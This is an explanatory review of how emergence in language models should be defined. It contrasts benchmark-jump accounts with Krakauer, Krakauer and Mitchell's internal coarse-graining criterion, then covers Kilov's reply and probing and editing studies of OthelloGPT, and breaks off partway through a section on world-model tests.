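# Defining emergence in language models by internal structure rather than benchmark jumps

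## What does a jump in a benchmark score leave unexplained?

In research on large language models, an emergent ability is usually one that small models lack and larger models have. Researchers find such abilities by giving the same set of test questions, called a benchmark, to models of increasing size. On some benchmarks, the score stays at zero or at the level of guessing across a wide range of sizes, then rises steeply. Most of the debate so far has been about these scores, but some researchers want to reserve the word "emergent" for cases where something specific has also changed inside the network, such as the formation of a new circuit or a simplified model of the data.

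### The parts of a language model

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks. For any sequence, it computes a probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To produce text, software picks one token, adds it to the end and runs the model again. In the main stage of training, the model's only task is to predict the next token, and nobody enters the rules of grammar or arithmetic by hand. Programmers specify how the network learns from data, but not how it produces a result, according to an explainer on emergence from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University.

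The weights (or parameters) are the numbers that training adjusts. A large model has billions of them. They start out random, and once training ends they stay the same for every input. Activations are the numbers the network computes as it turns a particular input into a prediction, so they differ from prompt to prompt.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that stacks layers. Each layer updates the activations at every position in the text and passes them on. Attention heads do part of this work. For each position, a head computes how much to draw on each earlier position, then brings in information in those proportions. One head may draw almost entirely on the previous token, while another may draw on earlier copies of the current one.

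Training lowers the model's loss. For a single token, the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is about 0.69 if p was 0.5 and about 0.11 if p was 0.9. An optimisation algorithm calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the average loss, shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many thousands of times. Developers save copies of the weights along the way, called checkpoints, which let researchers test what the network could do at step 1,000 or step 100,000.

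Average loss falls very predictably as developers add parameters, data and computing power, following a smooth curve close to a power law. Particular abilities are less predictable. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) compares average loss to seasonal averages and particular abilities to daily weather, because a broad average can change smoothly while its components fluctuate.

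### The score-based definition

Most later work takes its definition of emergence from Wei, Tay and colleagues' *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), which calls an ability emergent if smaller models do not have it and larger ones do. Wei and colleagues added that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models, and that scores stay near random until models reach some threshold of scale, then rise well above random. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still defines the term this way.

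The standard example of a jump is three-digit addition. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, tested several sizes of the model on questions such as "What is 556 plus 497?" Ganguli and colleagues report that versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters answered correctly less than 1% of the time, while the version with 13 billion reached 8% and the version with 175 billion reached 80%. Such addition stopped being a challenge for leading models years ago, so the example is now of historical interest.

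A second case from the same period, the Word in Context benchmark, shows why people found the pattern unsettling. The benchmark tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance even at its largest size, 175 billion parameters, and its developers suspected that the architecture or training objective was to blame. But according to Wei and colleagues, scale had been enough, because Google's PaLM, a model of the same general design, later rose above chance at 540 billion parameters.

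### The metric objection

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that the jumps come from how researchers score answers. Exact-match accuracy gives a point only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right independently with probability p, its accuracy on an answer of L tokens is about p^L.

If a model gets each token of a ten-token answer right with independent probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰. Raising p from 0.80 to 0.95, an increase of less than a fifth, raises accuracy more than fivefold, from about 11% to about 60%. At p = 0.50, accuracy is about one in a thousand, so the model would score zero on a 100-question test about nine times out of ten, even though it gets half the tokens right.

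The same arithmetic makes the jump in three-digit addition look much more gradual. If each of the sum's four digits is an independent token, accuracies of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to per-digit probabilities of about 0.32, 0.53 and 0.95, a fairly steady climb over a thirtyfold increase in model size. The independence assumption is false, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge (a missed carry can make more than one digit wrong), but the predicted curves resemble the published ones.

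They also tested the idea on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they kept the GPT-3 family's answers fixed but replaced accuracy with token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be changed, added or deleted to reach the right answer, the jump became a smooth slope. With more test questions, the small models scored above chance even on accuracy. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 benchmarks, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics. The researchers also created a jump in small networks trained to reconstruct photographs. The error fell smoothly, but an "emergent" ability appeared when they counted an image as a success only if its error was below a cutoff.

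*Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) had already reported that the loss on correct arithmetic answers improves smoothly with size, and Wei and colleagues had themselves warned that exact match can hide gradual progress. The 2023 paper by Schaeffer and colleagues still had a large effect. According to CSET, the US House Science Committee wrote that it had led to emergent abilities being "debunked". This overstates the conclusion of Schaeffer and colleagues, who state that some claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages and that language models may still have real ones.

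### Replies from continuous measures

Some researchers object to the substitute metric. If the correct sum is 21, the answers 22 and 11 each have one wrong digit, so token edit distance scores them equally, although 22 is much closer. Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, use this example to argue that a smooth metric which ignores the structure of the task may not measure progress on it. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) also finds that token edit distance correlates poorly with getting the word right on a word-unscrambling benchmark.

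Thresholds also appear in continuous measures. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same text. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, accuracy stayed at the guessing level of 25% until the training loss fell to about 2.2, and then rose. The probability of the correct option, which is continuous, showed the same threshold.

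Du and colleagues also looked at the Brier score, a squared-error measure that Schaeffer and colleagues had used to make jumps disappear. The score improved before the threshold, but until the loss fell to 2.2 it was no better than 0.75, the score of a model that gives each of four options 25% every time. The early improvement could therefore have come from models becoming less confident in their wrong answers without knowing anything more about the right ones. Du and colleagues found a bend in the curve followed by a gradual climb, which is good evidence that not all thresholds come from the metric, but weaker evidence that anything sudden happens.

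In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small transformers on addition, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. At many sizes the runs split into two clusters, one that could add numbers longer than those in training and one that could not. The split remained under a continuous error measure based on the loss. If a developer trains only one model per size, the model at one size may fall in the failing cluster and the model at the next size in the successful one. The plot will then show a jump even if the chance of success rises gradually with size.

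So the metric objection holds for some famous cases, probably including addition, but it doesn't explain jumps in general. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internals of AI models, reaches the same conclusion and adds that nobody has settled which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change in the mechanism.

### What both sides leave out

A network could in principle score 80% on a test of three-digit addition by storing the sums of most of the 810,000 ordered pairs as separate facts, or by adding column by column and carrying. The benchmark score would be the same for both methods, and a partial-credit metric would not necessarily distinguish them either. Testing the network on longer numbers would reveal the difference, as would tracing the computation inside it.

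Neither side of the dispute claimed to explain what changes inside the model. Wei and colleagues wrote that there were few compelling explanations for why abilities emerge as they do. Schaeffer and colleagues explicitly limited their thesis to changes in model outputs. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) observes that the dispute relies entirely on benchmark curves, and that no one has tested most of the 137 emergent abilities on Wei's list for an underlying mechanism.

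The shape of the curve is therefore weaker evidence than either side hoped. An all-or-nothing metric can jump when a network has become only slightly more accurate, and a smooth curve can average over many small, sudden changes. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* gives the example of asking GPT-3 models for the first and second presidents of the United States. Tiny models gave the correct answers almost no probability, middle-sized ones answered "George Washington" to both questions, and only larger ones told the two questions apart. The loss on the correct answer improved smoothly throughout.

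### Terms from physics and information theory

Most of the vocabulary in proposals for an internal definition comes from physics. One such term is coarse-graining, which means mapping many detailed states to fewer summary states. A piece of iron, for example, can be modeled as many tiny magnets, each pointing up or down. A full description lists the direction of every magnet, so 100 magnets have 2¹⁰⁰ possible lists. Replacing the list with the magnets' average direction is a coarse-graining, because the average has only 101 possible values.

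Most coarse-grainings, or summaries that leave out a system's details, are useless, but a good one supports predictions. For example, engineers calculate the flow of water from bulk quantities such as pressure and density, and knowing where each molecule is would hardly improve the calculation. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) proposes calling an ability of a language model emergent only if the network has formed summaries of this kind.

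A phase is a range of conditions over which a system's properties change smoothly, and a phase transition is the passage from one phase to another. In iron above about 770 °C, tiny magnets point in every direction and their average is zero. As the iron cools below that temperature, the magnets begin to line up and their average moves away from zero. Temperature is the control variable, the quantity an experimenter changes. The average direction is the order parameter, which tracks the formation of a particular structure, in this case alignment. For water freezing into ice, the order parameter would measure how regularly the molecules are arranged in a crystal.

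Wei and colleagues called the jumps they reported phase transitions, but they named no order parameter. A benchmark score is a poor candidate because it records what the system does without showing how its parts are arranged. Lubana and colleagues argue that researchers have to construct order parameters for networks, each designed to track one identified structure. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out another weakness in the analogy. Water freezes because its temperature falls, while the amount of water stays the same, whereas the original claims about language models concern what happens as the models get bigger.

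Mutual information, the last of the borrowed terms, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Toss a fair coin out of sight and call the result X. The uncertainty about X is one bit. A friend looks at the coin and gives a report, Y. If the report is always true, it removes all the uncertainty, and the mutual information between X and Y is 1 bit. If the friend ignores the coin and answers at random, it is 0. If the report is wrong one time in ten, it comes to about 0.53 bits. In symbols,

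I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

where H(X) is the uncertainty about X beforehand and H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty left once Y is known. In a network, X could be some property of the text and Y the activations of a group of units. A high value means that one could read the property off those activations. Whether the rest of the network makes any use of it is a separate matter.

### Model size and training time

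A sudden rise in a benchmark score can appear on two kinds of plot. In the plots of Wei and colleagues, each point is a different model at the end of its training, and the horizontal axis is either parameters or total training computation. The curves had similar shapes on both axes because most model families had increased parameters and computation together. In studies of checkpoints, all the points come from one model, and the horizontal axis is training time. A rise on the first kind of plot means that a bigger network ended up with an ability, while a rise on the second means that one network acquired it at a particular point in training.

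Most evidence about internal change comes from comparing checkpoints of the same model. Neighbouring checkpoints have the same layers and heads, so researchers can compare them piece by piece, which they can't do with a 13-billion-parameter model and a 175-billion-parameter one. Several of the large models in the original claims were also private, while smaller research models such as the Pythia family come with a full set of public checkpoints.

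Still, the axes are connected. Du and colleagues found that models of different sizes with the same training loss perform about equally well, whether they reached that loss by being large or by training for longer. With a fixed amount of data, loss depends on the number of parameters N roughly as

L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α,

where L∞ is the loss that no amount of size removes and N₀ and α are constants fitted to the data. If an ability appears only when the loss drops below some value η, then it appears only in models with N above N₀(η − L∞)^(−1/α). A threshold in loss thus becomes a threshold in size. Loss values depend on the tokenizer and the training text, however, so the figure of 2.2 does not carry over to other model families.

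In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) connect a jump in ability more directly to a model's internals. They tracked when Pythia models of 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each size, learned to continue a repeated string of numbers. The probability of the right token, a continuous measure, rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. Larger models learned the task earlier on average, and some of the small ones never learned it. Imposing attention patterns from just after the rise on the checkpoint just before it recovered most of the ability, which suggests that the earlier checkpoint had lacked those patterns.

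A sudden jump in ability during training can look like a jump between model sizes. Suppose an ability appears abruptly at step 200,000 in a small model and at step 80,000 in a large one. If training stops at step 143,000 for both, a plot of final scores shows an ability that only the large model has, even though the small model would have gained it with more training.

Other abilities may be out of a small model's reach however long it trains. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer needs a minimum number of layers to solve. Similarly, in Zhao and colleagues' addition task, one-layer models of every width tried failed on numbers longer than those in training, despite perfect accuracy on the training lengths. A plot of final scores looks the same whether a network needs more training or has too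 few layers. Checkpoints can show what forms in a network that succeeds, but applying such a result to the 2022 curves also requires an argument about why the smaller models failed, and nobody has supplied one for three-digit addition in GPT-3.

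## What do Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell require before calling an ability emergent?

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell propose calling an ability emergent if a network performs it successfully and does so using new coarse-grained variables in its internal structure. GPT-3's scores on three-digit addition would therefore not be enough, whichever metric produced them, without evidence of how the network adds. David Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell study complex systems at the Santa Fe Institute, and John Krakauer is a neuroscientist. They posted the paper in June 2025, and *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society A* published it in 2026.

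### Performance plus a simpler internal description

The carry in column addition could serve as such a variable. To work out the hundreds column of 556 + 497, a person needs the two hundreds digits and the carry from the tens column. The last two digits of each number can combine in 10,000 ways, but they affect the hundreds column only through the carry, which is either 0 or 1. The carry is therefore a coarse-graining of the lower digits. It also screens them off, meaning that once the carry is known, the lower digits don't help predict the hundreds column.

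A network that adds this way needs about 200 facts, namely the sum of every pair of digits with and without a carry. A network that memorised its answers could need up to 810,000, and nothing inside it would correspond to a carry.

Krakauer and colleagues require researchers, at minimum, to identify variables of this kind and show that they form an effective mechanism. This means that the variables predict what the system does, and that once they are known, its weights and activations add nothing to the prediction. Physicists call a set of rules stated only in summary variables an effective theory. If researchers could read a carry variable off a network's activations, they would still have to predict the network's answers from the digits and the carry alone, presumably including its mistakes.

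### Why suddenness and surprise don't settle the matter

This minimum does not require an abrupt change. In fluid dynamics, for example, density is one of the bulk quantities that engineers use, and it becomes useful gradually as the volume grows. A cube of air 10 nanometres across holds about 25 molecules, and that number varies by about 20% from moment to moment, so density is not much use at that size. A cube one micrometre across holds about 25 million molecules, and the variation is about 0.02%.

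As the number of molecules N grows, the relative variation shrinks smoothly, as 1/√N, and the bulk description becomes steadily more accurate. Fluid flow is still a clear case of emergence. A network could also acquire a summary gradually, with no jump in its score at any checkpoint, and the resulting ability could still count as emergent.

Krakauer and colleagues don't want "emergent" to mean "surprising". Philosophers often call behaviour weakly emergent if it is unexpected given the parts but follows from them in principle, and strongly emergent if it does not follow even in principle. Weak emergence therefore depends partly on what the observer expected. David Krakauer rejected both kinds in a January 2026 interview, Jim Rutt's *EP 329 Worldviews*.

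Both sides of the language-model debate cite the physicist Philip Anderson's essay "More Is Different" (1972). Wei and colleagues took from it that a change in quantity can produce a change in the kind of behaviour a system shows, while Krakauer and colleagues emphasise that the larger system has its own variables and laws. Some writers on complex systems do not object to Wei and colleagues' reading. *Emergence* (2025), a review that ranges from physics to sociology, credits them with making the phase-transition metaphor "concrete and rigorous".

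### Five conditions, and what each would look like in a network

Beyond the minimum, Krakauer and colleagues list several principles that scientists use to quantify emergence in other fields. The first is a break in scaling. Many systems follow one smooth rule as they grow, and a break means that the rule has changed because the parts have reorganised. In a network, the curve relating error to size or data would bend, and an identifiable new structure would form at the same point. Krakauer and colleagues accept one such case, a convolutional network (a design used mainly for images) in which a phase transition brought both a new form of representation and better performance. For language models, they cite a study of how a network learns syntax as a candidate.

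Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell are more doubtful about calling the benchmark jumps emergent. Temperature is a single number, whereas "scale" stands for billions of interacting parameters, a huge body of interdependent text, or both. Iron at 900 °C is never a permanent magnet, but size alone did not determine the outcome in Zhao and colleagues' addition experiments.

The next condition is criticality, which means that the system is at a phase transition. In iron at about 770 °C, patches of aligned atomic magnets form at every size, and a disturbance in one place can affect magnets far away. Most details of the atoms no longer matter at that point, so physicists can describe very different materials with the same few quantities. In a network at criticality, correlations between activations would fade slowly across layers or across the text, and a small change to one group of units could alter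 activity throughout. Criticality alone is weak evidence of an ability, since researchers can tune a random, untrained network to a critical point.

Compression means representing the data with fewer variables, for example by dropping redundant details and encoding common features efficiently. Krakauer and colleagues think the evidence of emergence is strongest when a system operates directly on the compressed variables to make better inferences. For addition, the network would have to calculate with the carry. Their main example from language-model research is OthelloGPT, a transformer trained on sequences of moves in the board game Othello, which appears to track the state of the board.

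The fourth condition is the appearance of a novel basis, a small set of elements that can be combined to build everything in a much larger set. A typical screen, for example, mixes 256 levels each of red, green and blue to produce about 16.8 million colours. A network with a new basis would represent a wide range of inputs as combinations of a few directions in its activations, and it could handle combinations that were not in its training data.

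The paper groups bases with manifolds, which are smooth, possibly curved surfaces with few dimensions that lie in a space with many dimensions. A network that represented colours on such a surface would place similar shades close together and could fill in a missing shade from its neighbours. Krakauer and colleagues found two examples especially persuasive: units for abstract features in a transformer, and regularly aligned features in image-processing networks. They add that relatively little is known about whether such structures exist in large language models.

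The last condition is generalisation, which they define as success in situations that differ qualitatively from the system's experience. For example, a network that adds numbers would have to handle longer numbers than any in its training data. Learning theory has standard measures of generalisation, but they work best when the environment stays the same, and people often have to act in radically different environments.

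The paper collects mixed evidence on this condition. Language models have extrapolated the behaviour of physical systems from lists of numbers, with no extra training for the task, but some abilities that researchers had called emergent turned out to be fragile. In one study the paper cites, researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems, and all the models tested did substantially worse. In an example from *Jagged Intelligence*, Mitchell's 2026 essay in The Yale Review, someone picks kiwis on three days and five of them are "a bit smaller than average". The models tested are now old, but the test is still a good one, because a network with a compact representation of the problem should not use the kiwis' size.

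### How many of the conditions have to hold?

Krakauer and colleagues would reserve the word "emergence" for cases that meet one or more of the conditions. That requirement alone would include far too many things, such as a ZIP archive, which is compressed, or an untrained network, which can be critical. Two abilities could also both count as emergent while having nothing in common, one because its error curve bends and the other because it generalises.

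The paper is not entirely clear about how its list of conditions relates to the minimum requirement. In one passage, the summary variables are the minimum and the other principles are further, more quantitative evidence, but in another the conditions are the test. The most workable reading is that the variables are compulsory and the conditions are different ways of showing that a network has them. On that reading, the ZIP archive fails because software has to unpack the file before it can use the contents, and the critical but untrained network fails because it has no ability that needs explaining.

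This makes the definition coherent, but it is still loose. The conclusions set no numerical threshold for how much a network must compress or how accurately the summary must predict its behaviour, so two researchers could agree on every measurement of a network and still disagree about whether its ability was emergent.

### Knowledge-out and knowledge-in

Krakauer and colleagues hold language models to a stricter standard of proof than flocks or fluids. They call flocks and fluids "knowledge-out" systems, in which complicated collective behaviour comes from many simple parts following simple rules. Craig Reynolds's 1987 computer simulation of a flock gave each bird three rules: avoid collisions, match its neighbours' velocity and stay close to them. Reynolds didn't program the flock's shape or movement, so the flocking itself was good evidence that the birds had organised themselves.

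In a "knowledge-in" system, much of the complexity enters from outside. A language model's training text contains proofs, recipes, chess games and arguments that people had already worked out. If a model writes a correct proof of Pythagoras' theorem, it may have formed a compact representation of geometry, or it may have learned from the many proofs in print. The behaviour would look the same in both cases, so Krakauer and colleagues hold that external evidence cannot establish emergence in such a system.

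How much a model can learn about the world from text depends on what language contains, and Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell consider three possibilities. Language could be a more or less complete compressed description of the world. It could mirror an internal language in which people think, so that more text would record more of the ways people have reasoned. Or it could work as a kind of programming language, with the training text supplying instructions for almost any computation. They find no definitive evidence for any of these, but argue that under each one, claims of emergence get weaker as the text carries more information about the world. In the extreme case, a network could match every detail of the world without ever forming a summary of it.

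Real networks are probably a long way from that limit, since they have to predict text they have never seen and so can't have stored. A more realistic worry is that a network has learned its summaries from people. Carrying, for instance, is a human invention that thousands of textbooks explain. A network that learned it from them would have a real coarse-grained variable, but one that people had already discovered. Whether that variable counts as new depends on whether "new" means new to the network or new to the world. The first meaning fits better with the paper's focus on what forms inside a network.

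Knowledge-in systems can still show emergence on this account. Brains also develop in complicated surroundings, and Krakauer and colleagues treat the groups of neurons that map space as an example of higher-level units that help an animal generalise. The source of a system's knowledge therefore affects how much evidence a claim of emergence needs, but does not determine whether the claim is true.

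### The program that works only when complete

Krakauer and colleagues point out that a program may be useless until its final control loop is in place, when its performance leaps. They do not think this leap makes the result emergent. If training is a kind of programming, the same would apply to a sudden jump in a language model's performance.

A simple sorting program behaves this way. It moves along a list of ten different numbers, compares each with the next and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. One pass fully sorts only 512 of the 3,628,800 possible orderings, or about one in 7,000. If the programmer adds a loop that repeats the pass nine times, the program sorts every list. On a benchmark that gives credit only for fully sorted lists, that one added instruction would raise the score from almost zero to 100%, but nobody would say that sorting had emerged, because the programmer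 had just finished writing the program.

The example shows convincingly that a jump is not sufficient evidence of emergence, but it is a weaker argument against emergence in trained networks, because no programmer writes a network's loops. If a network trained only on examples of sorted lists learned a compact procedure that worked on lists of any length, there would be a good case that it met the paper's own criterion. That case would not depend on whether its score had jumped or whether the procedure had been useless when half finished.

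### Verdicts on the claims made for language models

The paper sorts the claims about language models into three types and finds the evidence for all of them provocative but incomplete. One type is the sudden improvement with scale that Wei and colleagues described. Another is the ability that nobody specifically trained the model to have. Both depend on a series of assumptions:

- The ability is new and general, and does not come from memorised examples or shortcuts.
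- Simpler models do not have it.
- Nobody could have expected it from the training data and the size of the model.

Krakauer and colleagues say that nobody has conclusively verified any of these assumptions. The last one is odd for them to list, since they reject surprise as a definition of emergence. It makes more sense as a description of what other researchers had claimed.

The remaining type of claim is that a network trained to predict tokens has formed an internal model of the world. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell regard this type as the most promising because it concerns the network's internal structure. But they say there is only weak evidence that OthelloGPT's board representation causes its correct moves, and they cite other work suggesting that the network relies on a large collection of separate rules of thumb.

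All these verdicts are that emergence has not been shown, which does not rule it out. Krakauer and colleagues say there is not yet a theory of which tasks a model can master just by getting larger and which require it to reorganise internally.

### Emergent capability and emergent intelligence

An ability that met every condition would still be only an emergent capability. Krakauer and colleagues reserve the term "emergent intelligence" for "the internal use of coarse-grainings to solve a broad range of problems", where a solution to one problem can be applied to others by analogy, with little modification.

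Their model case is the inverse square law. Light from a small lamp spreads over a sphere of area 4πr², so doubling the distance r cuts its intensity to a quarter. The same mathematical form applies to gravity, the force between electric charges and sound. A physicist who understands it in one setting can use it in the others with very little change. Krakauer and colleagues call this doing "more with less", and contrast it with "vast assemblages of diverse calculators", which do more only by adding parts.

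They also argue that people can pass on understanding easily. In one experiment they describe, monkeys and people learned two sets of pairings between arbitrary symbols. After enough trial and error, neurons in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, developed a pattern of activity that allowed the learner to infer which set applied. A person who was told the rule could reach the same pattern within minutes. According to the paper, nobody has demonstrated this kind of change in a language model. An instruction in a prompt can change a model's behaviour at once, so the missing evidence is presumably of a change in its internal representations.

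Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell concluded in 2025 that language models had not met the bar for intelligence. In 2026, AI systems proved conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. The proofs show that these systems can solve problems whose answers were not in any training text, but not whether the networks used a few reusable concepts or a huge number of specialised ones.

In The Yale Review, Mitchell grants that AI has helped solve long-standing problems in mathematics and biology, but argues that the systems' uneven performance shows that their internal models, if they have any, "are not like ours". However, uneven performance is also evidence from behaviour. It makes a single compact model of the world less likely, but it leaves room for many compact models of narrower subjects.

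### Kilov's reply

The philosopher Daniel Kilov thinks most human thinking would fail the test for intelligence too. In *Emergence is Overrated* (2026), he argues that expertise consists largely of accumulated patterns, each useful in a narrow range of situations. If so, a machine made of millions of specialised modules, an "archipelago of experts", should count as generally intelligent.

Part of the evidence comes from a 1980 study of analogy by Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak. Participants first read about a general who captured a fortress by splitting an army into small groups that converged along different roads. They then had to work out how to destroy a stomach tumour with radiation without harming the surrounding healthy tissue. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. When participants read the story as part of a memory task,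 with no hint that it was relevant, only 3 of 15 produced the solution, and perhaps only one of those three had noticed the analogy. In two other experiments in the series, the researchers told participants to use the story, and 100% and 76% reached at least a partial solution.

Experts can be just as narrow. Kilov cites studies in which chess masters lost most of their advantage in remembering positions when the pieces were placed randomly, and in which the best bridge players had the most trouble adapting to changed rules. Surgeons' years of practice did not predict their performance on a surgical simulator.

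Kilov suggests that even some scientists who made several great discoveries were lucky. He writes that if 10,000 people each toss a coin 20 times, about ten will get 15 or more heads. The correct figure is about 200, which strengthens his argument.

The reply somewhat weakens the account of intelligence, though less than it might seem. Fifteen people is a small sample, and the high success rates with a hint suggest that many people can apply an analogy once they know one is available, but find it hard to notice. Kilov also accepts that the inverse square law is a case of emergent intelligence, so the disagreement is about how common such cases are and whether intelligence requires them.

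Kilov restates the criterion for emergent capabilities without disputing it. An ability can be narrow and still depend on a coarse-grained variable, as in the chess studies. A master's memory for real positions is usually explained by the master seeing a few familiar groups of pieces where a beginner sees two dozen separate ones. Those groups are summaries based on the regularities of real games, so they fail on random boards. An archipelago of experts could therefore contain thousands of emergent capabilities, each with its own internal shortcuts, and still lack emergent intelligence.

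Kilov's evidence would be a problem for the capability criterion only if the criterion required broad generalisation, because many human skills would then fail it. Meeting any one of the conditions is enough, which avoids this problem but makes the criterion looser.

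## Do language models build simplified internal models of their data?

Small transformers can build simplified internal models of their data when the data come from a board game or another process with simple, known rules. There is much less evidence that full language models do the same. Researchers have mostly studied the simple cases because they can work out in advance what a good summary of the data would contain, then look for it in the network.

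### Screening off and causal states

Let X be the detailed state of a system, V a summary computed from X, and F the system's future. The summary screens off the details if

P(F | X, V) = P(F | V).

In terms of mutual information, the condition is I(X; F | V) = 0, meaning that once V is known, X provides no further information about the future F.

A complete copy of X also satisfies the formula, so a useful summary must also be small. Computational mechanics, a theory of prediction, identifies the smallest one. It groups histories that give the same probabilities for every possible future, and it calls these groups causal states. In *Computational Mechanics* (1999), Shalizi and Crutchfield showed that causal states are the coarsest grouping of histories that loses no predictive information. The name is a little misleading, because the definition concerns only prediction, and causal states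 can be found without changing anything in the system.

One example is a sequence of ones and zeros in which two zeros never occur in a row. After a one, the next symbol is equally likely to be a zero or a one. After a zero, it is always a one. For forecasting, the 144 possible histories of ten symbols fall into two groups, those that end in a one and those that end in a zero. Merging the groups would make forecasts worse, and splitting the first group by its last two symbols would not improve them, because 01 and 11 lead to the same probabilities.

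A forecaster who knows the current causal state never has to reread the sequence, because, as *Taxonomy of Prediction* (2025) explains, that state and the next symbol determine the next state. *The Origins of Computational Mechanics* (2017) calls the machine made up of these states and transitions the process's "effective theory". Krakauer and colleagues use the same term for what they hope to find inside a network.

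But a network could predict this sequence perfectly while keeping all ten symbols in its activations, so its predictions alone would not show whether it had formed the summary.

### Reading the board in OthelloGPT

The best-known search for such a summary uses the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same position, but the position and the player to move determine everything that can legally follow. If the players choose their moves at random, positions are the causal states of the game.

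In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer called OthelloGPT on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The network received each game as a list of squares, such as A4 or H6, with no rules or description of the board. On new games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, they chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it, and the error rate was still only 0.02%.

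They then used probes to look for the board in the network's activations. A probe is a separate classifier trained to predict some property from those activations, in this case whether a square is black, white or empty. Linear probes, which can only compute weighted sums of the activations, were wrong about more than 20% of squares. Probes with two layers had an error rate as low as 1.7%.

When a probe succeeds, the activations must contain the information in some form, but the probe may compute much of the answer itself. The moves determine the board, so a powerful enough probe could calculate the position from activations that stored only the list of moves. Li and colleagues checked for this by training the same kind of two-layer probe on the activations of an untrained network, where it got about 25% of squares wrong. The better result on OthelloGPT therefore depended on something the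 network had learned.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) strengthened this conclusion in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* by identifying a simpler code for the board. They found that OthelloGPT represents each disc as "mine" or "yours" relative to the player about to move. A black disc is therefore "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, which is why linear probes for black and white had failed. With the new labels, a linear probe classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly.

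The result holds across several networks. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) tested seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello games and found that all seven had learned the layout of the board.

### Editing the board

Even a perfect probe doesn't show whether the rest of the network uses the information. To find out, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes as expected.

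In 1,000 positions, Li and colleagues adjusted OthelloGPT's activations until the probe's output changed for one square, then let the network finish its calculation. They compared the edited board's N legal moves with the network's top N predictions, counting both illegal moves and omissions. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. In another 1,000 cases, using positions that no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The second result is especially convincing because the network can't have seen those positions in training.

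Nanda and colleagues got similar results by adding a single direction, such as "mine", to the activations at each layer. Errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10 when they flipped a disc's colour, and from 2.73 to 0.02 when they erased a disc. *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations* (Baldwin, 2024) also reports near-perfect edits with linear probes.

These experiments are hard to reconcile with Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell's view that there is only weak evidence for the board representation causing the legal moves. The edits removed around 95% of the errors, and separate groups got this result with different methods. Krakauer and colleagues do not explain why they consider the evidence weak, and they call the representation "causally relevant" in the same passage.

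A narrower version of their doubt is reasonable, because the edits show that later layers respond to the board but don't rule out other ways of finding legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of a game, OthelloGPT often computes the right legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. Any given empty square becomes more likely to be a legal move as a game goes on, so simpler cues may be enough. Yet edits still worked in that half of the game, cutting errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the network probably uses the board alongside some shortcuts.

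### A bag of heuristics

Krakauer and colleagues make a stronger case when they question how economical OthelloGPT's internal model is. They cite an analysis that describes it as a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of local rules with no general procedure behind them. For example, one neuron implements the rule that if a player has just taken A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 now belong to that player. The neuron does not apply this rule elsewhere on the board. The rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers correct the errors.

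OthelloGPT may not have been able to track the board in a simpler way. A person would update the board after every move, but Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer working this way would need a layer for each move. A game can last 60 moves, and OthelloGPT has eight layers.

The heuristics also produce the board representation. A network can compute a compact summary without using a compact method, just as someone could find the carry in an addition problem by looking it up in a long table. So the analysis is evidence against the claim that OthelloGPT learned the rules of Othello in a compact form, but not against the claim that it tracks the board position.

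### Same position, same future

By definition, histories in the same causal state have the same future. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into tests of a network's output. If two histories lead to the same state, the network should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different states, and a continuation is legal after only one of them, the network should allow it only after that one.

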